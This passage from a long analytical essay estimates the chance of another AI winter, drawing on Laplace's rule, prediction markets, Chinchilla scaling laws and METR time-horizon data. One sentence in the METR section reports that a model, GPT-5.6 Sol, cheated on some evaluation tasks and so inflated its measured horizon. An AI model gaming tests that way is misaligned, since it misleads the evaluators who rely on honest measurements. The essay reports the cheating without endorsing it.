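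By October 2026, all Prime members could use Alexa+ at no extra charge, according to Hively's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026). It had just launched in Japan, where non-members will eventually pay 3,000 yen a month, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Bundling Alexa+ with Prime will attract users, but it doesn't show whether many people would pay for Alexa itself. Some of Alexa's developers doubted in 2024 that they would.

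Customers also still use Alexa for familiar tasks. At the Japanese launch of Alexa+, Amazon said that customers there had used Alexa over the past year for 2.6 billion smart home actions, such as turning on lights, and 520 million hours of music. The five new devices that Amazon (2026) announced the same day included a bedside clock. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) reports the usage figures and describes a demonstration in which a presenter asked for a table for four at a favorite restaurant on a particular evening, and Alexa+ began checking for space. M never learned to do this task on its own, but one staged request cannot show how often Alexa+ succeeds.

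Shopping may be changing more. Amazon says more than 400 million people used its assistant Alexa for Shopping within a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Like Amazon's earlier claim about Echo owners, this figure counts people who tried the assistant, not what they bought.

Muse, Meta's personal agent, carries out tasks across a user's accounts. CNA reported in October 2026, in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up in a month and a half. OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases. Fortune reported in December, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that OpenAI had just opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. It is too early to know how many of these users will stay.

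Unlike M, these agents face shops that refuse to deal with them, however well the agents understand a request. Amazon has kept Muse out of its store, and Jassy calls outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient", though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

### Discounting the promise, the date or the method

The promises of 2016 have had different fates.

| Promise | By 2018 | By late 2026 |
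|---|---|---|
| People can converse with software about anything | Not met | Largely met |
| An assistant runs errands without hidden staff | Not met | Partly met |
| Bots replace apps | Not met | Not met |
| Speakers pay for themselves through voice shopping | Not met | Not shown |

Someone who decided in 2018 that computers would not hold a general conversation in the foreseeable future was wrong within five years. The case is therefore a poor reason to dismiss outright a promise about what software will be able to do. The promises about business have done worse. Computers can now hold a conversation, but that has not made apps obsolete or smart speakers profitable.

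Doubting only the date would have worked better. ChatGPT appeared six years and eight months after Nadella's speech, so a skeptic who had added five to ten years would have been right about conversation. But that skeptic might have been right by luck, because expecting a delay means assuming that the current work will eventually succeed. M was not going to reach general conversation by collecting more examples of tasks like restaurant bookings. In 2017, while Facebook was replacing conversation with buttons, Google's researchers published the breakthrough, the transformer.

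The evidence best supports discounting the method, as several specialists did at the time. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University told Scientific American that chatbots were not the intelligent systems researchers were aiming for. Boris Katz of MIT, who had worked on computers' use of language for 40 years, was unimpressed by virtual assistants. According to the headline of a 2019 MIT Technology Review article about him, he thought they were doomed without a new approach to AI. Wooldridge, whom Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, traced most internet chatbots to Eliza, a 1960s program that turned keywords from a user's sentences into canned questions. He wrote, "Chatbots of this kind are not AI." Soon afterward, most people came to use the term "AI" for a different kind of chatbot.

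Other warning signs required no theory of language to recognize. Facebook's estimate of the data it needed had risen perhaps a hundredfold, and people were still doing most of M's work. Facebook did not volunteer either fact, but an outsider could have asked about both.

A skeptic who rejects a method still has to estimate when a better one will arrive, and this case is little help with that. The wait was about six years in this case, but neural networks took about four decades to recover after losing funding around 1970. Doubts about a method are therefore a reason to consider a wider range of arrival dates for a better one, including some early dates.

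For investors, choosing the right method could matter more than predicting what people would want. Amazon was right that people would want to talk to computers, and it had put Alexa into more than 500 million devices, but OpenAI, which had no devices, released the first chatbot that could talk about nearly anything. Microsoft hedged better than Amazon by investing $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, while it still offered its own assistant, Cortana.

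## Estimating the chance of another winter from a few cases

IBM's Watson Health and the chatbots of 2016 failed without causing an AI winter. Someone estimating the chance of another winter could ignore them as product failures or count them as small booms that ended harmlessly. Because there are so few cases, choices like this can change the estimate a great deal.

### Counting the cycles

Historians usually count two AI winters. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) write in *A Brief History of AI* that the field has "essentially fallen apart twice in its lifetime". They date the first winter from funding cuts in the late 1960s to the 1980s, whereas Grunewald dates it from 1974 to 1980. A historian who counts two winters has to treat cuts in different subjects and countries, spread over several years, as a single event.

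Haigh counts one winter because he looks for a decline across the whole field, and he finds none in the 1970s. He notes in Communications of the ACM that by 1978 one in 11 members of the Association for Computing Machinery belonged to its AI group. His account leaves open what happened to the first boom. If AI kept growing into the 1980s, there has been one completed boom, and it ended in a winter. If the early hopes collapsed around 1973 while the field went on growing, there have been two completed booms and one winter.

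Third, historians may have overlooked some booms. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes a surge of research between 2000 and 2010 on the semantic web, a plan to publish information online in a logical form that programs could reason about. Programs called software agents would then run errands for people across the web. The surge faded, and most people who remember those years now think of them as an AI winter.

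Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published charts of AI's summers and winters and rescaled each so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest was −10. The charts typically showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentioned the semantic web. They are not all independent, since Toosi and colleagues adapted theirs from a 2018 chart that is also in the collection. Because of the rescaling, they also can't show whether one winter was worse than another.

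Including the semantic web, a boom in one branch of AI, raises the number of booms to three, with two winters. Someone who includes it should also include other branches, such as machine translation and early neural networks, whose funding did collapse. The resulting rate would measure how often booms in branches of AI end in winters, which is useful to an investor in one kind of product but is little evidence about the whole field.

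### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate a probability from a short record. If *s* of *n* past booms ended in a winter, his formula gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the chance that the next one will too. For two winters in two booms, this is 75%.

The rule follows from two assumptions. One is that every boom has the same unknown chance *p* of ending in a winter, whatever happened to the others. The other is that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The calculation for two winters in two booms goes like this:

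1. If the chance is *p*, the probability of two winters in a row is *p* × *p*, or *p*².
2. High values of *p* therefore become more credible than low ones, in proportion to *p*².
3. Multiplying by 3 makes these weights add up to 1 over the whole range.
4. The average value of *p*, using the weights 3*p*², is 3/4.

The same weights show how uncertain the estimate is. The probability that *p* lies below any value *x* is *x*³, which equals 5% when *x* is about 0.37 and 95% when *x* is about 0.98. So the true chance has a 90% probability of lying between 37% and 98%.

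| Winters and completed booms | What a forecaster has to believe | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | AI grew without a break until the late 1980s | 67% | 22% to 97% |
| 1 in 2 | The first boom ended, but no winter followed | 50% | 14% to 86% |
| 2 in 2 | The usual account | 75% | 37% to 98% |
| 2 in 3 | The usual account, plus the semantic web | 60% | 25% to 90% |

The dispute about the 1970s changes the estimate by up to 25 percentage points, but each interval is more than 60 points wide, so the chance would remain very uncertain even if historians settled the dispute. The record still makes a very low chance per boom unlikely, if we accept Laplace's assumptions.

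The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. The rule gives the same answer as adding two imaginary booms to the record, one that ended in a winter and one that did not. With only two real booms, half of the evidence is imaginary. A forecaster who believes that most technologies avoid long, field-wide slumps might add two more imaginary booms without winters. The estimate would then fall from 75% to 50%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

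### From a rate per boom to a rate per year

Someone deciding whether to start a five-year research project needs to know the chance of a winter within those five years. It is better to estimate this by counting years rather than booms, because a chance per boom doesn't specify when a winter would come.

On the usual account, two AI winters have begun in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, a rate of about 2.9% a year. At that rate, the chance that no winter begins in a given year is 68/70, or about 97.1%. The chance that none begins in five years is (68/70)^5, or about 87%, so the chance that at least one does is about 13%. If only the winter of the late 1980s counts, that chance falls to about 7%.

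A winter can begin only during a boom, so the estimate should count only boom years, not earlier winters or the quiet years between booms. If we use Grunewald's dates for the winters and date the present boom from AlexNet in 2012, the boom years are 1956 to 1974, 1980 to 1987, and 2012 to 2026, a total of 39 years. Two winters in 39 boom years puts the chance of a winter starting at about 5.1% a year, or 23% over five years.

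| Winters and years counted | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 70 years | 1.4% | 7% | 13% | 25% | 35% |
| 2 in 70 years | 2.9% | 13% | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| 2 in 39 boom years | 5.1% | 23% | 41% | 65% | 79% |

The boom may therefore be very likely to end in a winter eventually but unlikely to do so soon. At 5.1% a year, the chance of a winter reaches 75% only after about 26 years of continuous boom. Even if Hanson is right that this boom will end like the earlier ones, someone who bet against a winter in the next five years would probably win.

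Unlike Laplace's rule, the yearly method takes into account that the present boom has already lasted 14 years without a winter. How much this lowers the estimate depends on when the boom began. If it began with ChatGPT in 2022, there have been only 29 boom years in total, and the five-year chance rises from 23% to about 30%. Disagreements about the exact dates of the old winters matter less. Ending the first boom in 1969, roughly as Toosi and colleagues do, raises the chance only to 26%.

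All these figures are as uncertain as the per-boom ones because they also rest on one or two events. Two events in 39 years give a standard 90% interval of about 4% to 55% for the chance of another winter within five years.

They also assume that a winter is no more likely to start in a boom's tenth year than in its second. But the risk could rise as debts and unmet promises pile up, or fall as the technology becomes too useful to give up. The first boom lasted about 18 years and the second about seven, and two such different lengths can't show which is more likely.

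### Adding evidence about the present boom

Most people would adjust the historical rate for what they know about present AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much to adjust it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, so a 75% chance of a winter becomes odds of 3 to 1. The forecaster then estimates how many times more likely the new evidence would be if no winter were coming than if one were.

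Suppose a piece of evidence, perhaps a very large number of paying customers, is five times more likely to appear in a boom that will not end in a winter than in one that will. Suppose also that 300 of 400 booms will end in a winter and 100 will not. If the evidence appears in 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, it appears in 30 booms that will end in a winter and 50 that will not. Seeing it therefore lowers the odds of a winter from 3:1 to 3:5, or from a 75% chance to 37.5%.

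The factor of five is only an illustration. Nobody can measure it, since that would require a large collection of booms, some with the evidence and some without. The table shows how the result depends on the factor and on the starting estimate.

| Starting estimate | Evidence 2 times likelier without a winter | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| 60% | 43% | 23% | 13% |
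| 67% | 50% | 29% | 17% |
| 75% | 60% | 37.5% | 23% |

A forecaster who accepts the usual history but finds the present evidence against another winter very strong will estimate a lower chance of one than a forecaster who accepts Haigh's history but finds that evidence weak. People who disagree about another winter should therefore spend at least as much time debating the strength of the present evidence as debating the 1970s.

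The boom of the 1980s gives some idea of which evidence deserves a large factor. Optimists in 1984 could already cite satisfied customers and several funders, so facts like these can't be very rare in booms that end badly, and they deserve a small factor. Use by hundreds of millions of people could deserve a larger one.

A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. AI companies have high revenue largely because many people use their products, so a forecaster who has already allowed for wide use should give revenue a much smaller factor. If the forecaster instead gave each a factor of five and multiplied them, the odds of another winter would fall from 3:1 to 3:25, or a probability of about 11%.

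The same method works for the chance of a winter within a set period. Starting from 23% over five years, dividing the odds by five gives about 6%. This is close to Grunewald's 5%, though his forecast covered a somewhat longer period and used a looser definition of winter. So someone can take the past winters seriously and still arrive at an estimate that low, provided the present evidence really is that strong.

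### Problems with the cases themselves

These calculations treat the booms as independent trials, like coin tosses, but the first two were not fully independent. DARPA was the main American funder of AI in both, and many of the same researchers led the field. If both booms ended partly because of one agency's habits, the two winters are closer to one piece of evidence about AI than to two.

Memories of one boom could also affect the next. Investors who know about past winters might be more careful, which would make another less likely, or they might sell at the first bad news, which could cause one. The 1984 panel's warnings did not prevent the winter that followed.

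The booms also differed from one another, especially in who paid for them. If such differences matter, the booms had different chances of ending in a winter, and the average of those chances may not apply to the present boom. This is again a problem of choosing a reference class, which more arithmetic can't solve.

Another difficulty is that the count of past winters may be too high. Haigh finds that the idea of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history, and that it is "becoming firmly entrenched", for example on Wikipedia. Once people expect AI's history to consist of cycles, they are likely to find a winter in any decade with some bad news.

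People also tend to notice a boom because of how it ended. Histories soon drop fashions that fade quietly, as the semantic web did, because they make a less interesting story than a bankrupt industry. So the record probably contains too few booms with harmless endings. Adding one more would lower Laplace's estimate from 75% to 60%, adding two would lower it to 50%, and adding four would lower it to 37.5%, the same result as with the invented evidence in the example above.

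Software agents may be another such case. In 1996 one researcher warned that an information business that failed to invest in them "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he and a colleague conceded that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen joke that investing may have been the fatal choice. Nobody calls the disappointment an AI winter. Agents have since returned, and in December 2024 Microsoft's Satya Nadella predicted that they would take over the work of most business software. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen note that the earlier disappointment proves nothing about the new agents.

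One remedy is to define a winter before anyone knows whether it will happen. Anthony (2018) did this in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the index's value at the end of 2021. Such questions prevent forecasters from changing the definition afterward, but producing a useful rate would take decades of them.

### What forecasters said in 2025 and 2026

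Forecasting sites and betting markets have published many probabilities about the end of the AI boom. They range from 6% to 66%, mostly because they concern different events.

On Manifold, people bet with play money. The question in Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* would resolve "yes" if either of two things happened during a three-month period in 2026:

- The seven largest American technology stocks stayed at least 20% below their peak.
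- The Nasdaq-100 share index fell by at least 15%, and major financial media blamed the bursting of an AI bubble.

The first condition does not require AI to be the cause. Technology shares fell by more than that in 2022, when interest rates were rising, and ChatGPT was released late that year.

Traders on Manifold put the chance at 45% in December 2025 and 25% in March 2026. The figure should have fallen to somewhere in the high 30s just because less of the year remained. The rest of the drop reflects a change of opinion or the arrival of new traders, who could move the price because only 24 people had taken part by December.

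Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* was stricter and had a later deadline. It resolves yes only if at least three major news outlets describe a lasting downturn as an AI crash or something equivalent, and blame it mainly on AI itself. One way for a downturn to qualify is for at least three leading AI companies to lose 30% of their share value and stay that low for three months. In April 2026 traders gave a yes a 39% chance. Such a downturn would be a severe market crash, but AI research and use could continue through it.

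In the same month, traders in Manifold's *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* gave a 65% chance that economists will generally agree that markets significantly overvalued AI companies at some point this decade. One commenter thought the true chance was 15% or less but did not want to tie up money in a bet for five years. Prices in small markets with distant deadlines can stay wrong for this reason.

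Traders betting real money on Polymarket put the chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of 2026 at 6% on October 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). The other 94% includes cases where AI shares could fall a long way without meeting the market's conditions, although the article interprets it as the chance that "the AI trade holds". Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by* mentions a crash in South Korean shares in June and July 2026, after demand for AI memory chips slowed, and traders still considered the bubble intact three months later.

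The 6% also covered less than 12 weeks. At the same rate, the risk over a full year would be about 24%, so Polymarket's traders may have been no more confident than Manifold's.

Other forecasts concern sales and spending. Good Judgment Open's *When will NVIDIA's quarter-over-quarter Data Center revenue decline?* (2025) asked when the chipmaker's data center revenue would next fall below the previous quarter's. By January 2026 the crowd's answers implied a 66% chance of a decline by about July 2027. Even a small decline would count, so a single delayed shipment of chips might be enough.

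The forecasting company FutureSearch put the chance of a pullback in AI capital spending at 13%. FutureSearch's *AI capex pullback 2026* attributes part of that figure to ambiguous wording, because someone who read the conditions very literally might count canceled projects as a pullback even if total spending kept rising.

### A bet on a crash

Two users of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote much more demanding conditions. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if AI did not crash by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if it did. (This Marcus is not the AI critic Gary Marcus.) At those stakes, Remmelt would break even if the chance of a crash were one in six, or about 17%. A crash meant that at least two of these things had happened:

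- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-center revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

None of these was close to happening, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost the bet. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was roughly $13 billion, according to Polymarket. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $41 billion in a single quarter of that year, according to Good Judgment Open, which is almost five times the limit in the bet.

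Remmelt's estimates varied widely. While looking for someone to bet with, Remmelt mentioned a guess of 40% for a crash that year, but said it would be lower under precise criteria. According to the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt lowered the estimated chance of winning after the bet to one in four, and then to about one in eight. In a separate series of updates in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt's estimate of a crash moved between 40% and 80% in response to news such as Microsoft's cancellation of some data-center deals. Remmelt later called some of these changes overreactions.

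The bet also shows how hard it is to write conditions that stay sensible during fast growth. Grunewald's test, a halving of AI investment, is too easy to meet when spending has risen quickly. The largest cloud and data-center companies spent $416 billion on capital projects in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If that spending halved in 2027, it would be only slightly less than in 2025.

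### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. The published highlights of its November and December 2025 survey included no question about an AI winter. The closest question was about the number of very large data centers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the total capacity of these data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, while superforecasters expected 86.

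Most of the panel evidently did not expect construction to stop soon. But this is weaker evidence against a winter than it seems, because data centers remain standing when investment falls. Companies could build quickly until 2028, cut their spending by more than half and still have far more capacity in 2030 than in 2024. A median also doesn't measure the chance of unlikely outcomes, so an expert could expect 92 gigawatts and still think there was a one-in-five chance of a winter.

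The panel's members also disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Some panelists attributed the high valuations and rapid construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue.

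### Comparing the forecasts with the historical rates

Few of these forecasts concern an AI winter directly. In one that does, Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, traders gave a 24% chance in September 2025 that people would intentionally halt AI progress for at least a year by the end of 2030. Governments might do this by law, for example, or the leading developers by agreement. The question does not require investment to fall, and according to its description, judging the outcome will be subjective. Neither of the two winters usually counted began as a deliberate attempt to stop AI, so the historical rates leave out this possibility, and anyone who takes it seriously has to add it separately.

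The forecasts about shares and sales are still useful as rough upper limits. If investors cut AI funding by half and kept it low for years, Nvidia's sales and the share prices of AI companies would almost certainly fall. Those falls can also happen without a winter, so a winter brought on by investors should be less likely than the falls over the same period. Traders who gave a 39% chance of a severe AI crash before 2028 should put the chance of such a winter by then well below 39%. The highest historical rate in the table, 5.1% a year, comes to about 10% over two years, which is well below that limit.

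## Whether predictable scaling breaks the pattern

The historical rate of AI winters applies to the present boom only if this boom can fail the way earlier ones did. People who doubt this often point to scaling laws. Enthusiasts in the 1960s saw programs solve small problems and assumed that they would solve larger ones too. Developers of large language models can measure how a model's error falls as they add computing power, and can estimate the result of a larger training run before they pay for it.

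### The Chinchilla formula

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its error is low when it gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

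- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a are fitted numbers that describe how much error comes from a model being too small, and how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows.
- B and b do the same for error that comes from too little training text.

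The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Developers can reduce only the two fractions. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D, so the formula also gives the price of halving the reducible error:

1. Halving A/N^a requires a model 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as large.
2. Halving B/D^b requires 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as much text.
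3. Together they require 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times as much computing power.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the predictions worse. The narrow uncertainty ranges had been a clue, because they would have required about 600,000 training runs and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

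| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Growth in model size to halve the rest | 7.7 times | 7.3 times |
| Growth in text | 11.9 times | 6.7 times |
| Growth in computing power | 91 times | 49 times |

Even by the corrected formula, what looks like a small gain takes far more computing power. Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its name, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of about 1.97, which means it typically gave the right next token a probability of about 14%. With 49 times the computing power, that would rise to 15%, and by the same formula no amount of computing power would raise it above about 16%.

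Hoffmann and colleagues were correcting a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised developers with ten times more computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Kaplan's team had measured many models partway through training schedules meant for longer runs, which made short training look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, a model four times its size, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla's training run was about 190 times larger than the largest in one of the main experiments behind their conclusion, so they had made a real prediction well beyond that experiment's data. But developers had relied on an earlier curve for two years and built oversized models as a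 result.

The 2022 formula has limits too. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the original data well, but its predictions for larger models become less accurate as the gap in computing power between them and the original models widens. The formula's best-known rule, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, is best only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

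### The argument from measured curves

The argument that scaling breaks the historical pattern has three steps:

1. Error falls predictably as developers add computing power and text.
2. Lower error makes models more useful.
3. Computing power and text will keep growing.

If all three hold, progress should not stall as it did in earlier booms, when the methods could not scale. A thousand times more computing power would have let the block-stacking program of the 1960s handle 17 blocks instead of 15 in the same time. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the same increase removes about 70% of a language model's reducible error.

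Expert systems grew only when someone knew what the program lacked and wrote a rule for it, and each added rule raised the cost of upkeep. A developer who trains a larger language model does not need to know which facts or skills the smaller one lacked. Training costs rise steeply with size, but they are mostly for chips and electricity, which companies can buy more easily than they could find people able to maintain thousands of rules.

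The first step is the best supported, despite the corrections.

### From lower error to longer tasks

Lower error usually brings better results, but not on every task. Chinchilla averaged more than seven points higher than Gopher on a large set of multiple-choice exams, yet in college mathematics it scored 32%, compared with Gopher's 37% and about 25% for guessing. A customer could not have used the formula to predict which abilities would improve.

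METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures abilities more directly. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
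2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
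| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Under the original trend, it had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown just over threefold a year.

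METR's trend plots ability against a model's release date, so it is not a scaling law. It combines the effects of more computing power, better training methods and better software around the model. The trend shows that some combination of these has worked for seven years, but not which matters most or how long the progress will last.

The individual measurements are also very uncertain. Before METR added longer tasks in November 2026, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the figure was, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR endorsed neither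 number.

The growth rate of METR’s time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doublings also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This means the trend understates recent progress relative to early progress.

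The research group Epoch AI takes a broader approach. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so people can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic keeps a similar index for its own models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as they did before.

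"1.9 times as fast" means something only if each point on the scale represents an equal gain in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether ten points at the top of an AI index represent the same gain as ten points at the bottom. By this argument, claims that AI is improving exponentially and claims that it has stalled are both poorly founded. The objection is weaker against time horizons, because an employer can put a value on a week's work, but it still applies to claims about how quickly "intelligence" is growing.

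### How much shorter the horizon is in real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, a computer can check most of the results, and the people METR times are new to the project, so they are more like new hires than experienced employees. Agents did worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in other subjects, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length.

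OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their models perform in their own employees' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with the time horizons that METR's trend implies for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizon is 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

These ratios can be converted into a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI's progress on real work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, it is about a year and a half behind at the present pace. Someone who expected AI to do a month-long project in 2027, based on METR's chart, should then expect it in real offices in 2028 or 2029. That delay is much shorter than the thirty years by which Simon's chess prediction missed. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much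 more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether the delay will stay the same or grow.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Each halving of the reducible error takes 49 times as much computing power as the last, so steady progress requires developers to buy exponentially more of it. Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, if it were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Electricity would be the first limit, followed by the supply of chips and then data. That increase would remove about 80% of the reducible error, according to the corrected formula.

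More recent forecasts also show electricity growing, but not nearly fast enough to halve the error even once by itself. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecast for very large data centers implies about 2.6 times as much capacity in 2030 as in 2024. If training kept the same share of that power, chips would also have to do 19 times more work per watt. Spending has grown faster, with the largest data-center companies nearly doubling their capital spending in 2026.

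Text may run out sooner. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion. Halving the error from there would take about 9 trillion tokens, halving it again about 62 trillion, and a third halving more than 400 trillion. Developers can reuse text, train on images and video, or have models write new material, but the original formula is based on fresh human text and may not hold for substitutes.

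In 2024 and 2025 many people wondered whether larger training runs were still worth their cost. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, had not produced very large jumps. He had thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was a real possibility, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. The horizon still grew faster than before, doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record.

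Two newer methods that are not part of the Chinchilla formula probably contributed. One is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and so uses more computing power on each question.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh makes the same point about DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems, which could learn without human labels because the game's rules determine the score. Reinforcement learning may also have given progress a temporary boost. A developer can raise the share of its computing power used for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% only once, and after that it has to buy more chips.

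Part of the recent improvement does not depend on longer reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which the model had to answer without writing out any steps. Astra's 50% time horizon on this test was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had not expected models to reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but it suggests that the underlying model had improved a lot.

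AI itself may be becoming an input to AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up its research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

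Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra's extrapolation also rests on a single doubling of speed, so it is much weaker evidence than a trend that has held since 2019. It is still a reason to take very early dates seriously, as well as late ones.

### The curves of the 1970s and 1980s

Forecasters also had a measured curve to extrapolate in at least one earlier boom. The three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 that Muehlhauser found, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the brain's.

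Computing power per dollar kept growing for decades, roughly as Moravec and Waltz expected. But their curve measured only how fast machines could calculate. To predict intelligence from it, they had to assume that suitable programs would exist by the time the hardware did. In 1984 Minsky and Schank saw that better hardware had done little to improve the programs. They thought expert systems were largely 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical, and that real advances would need new ideas.

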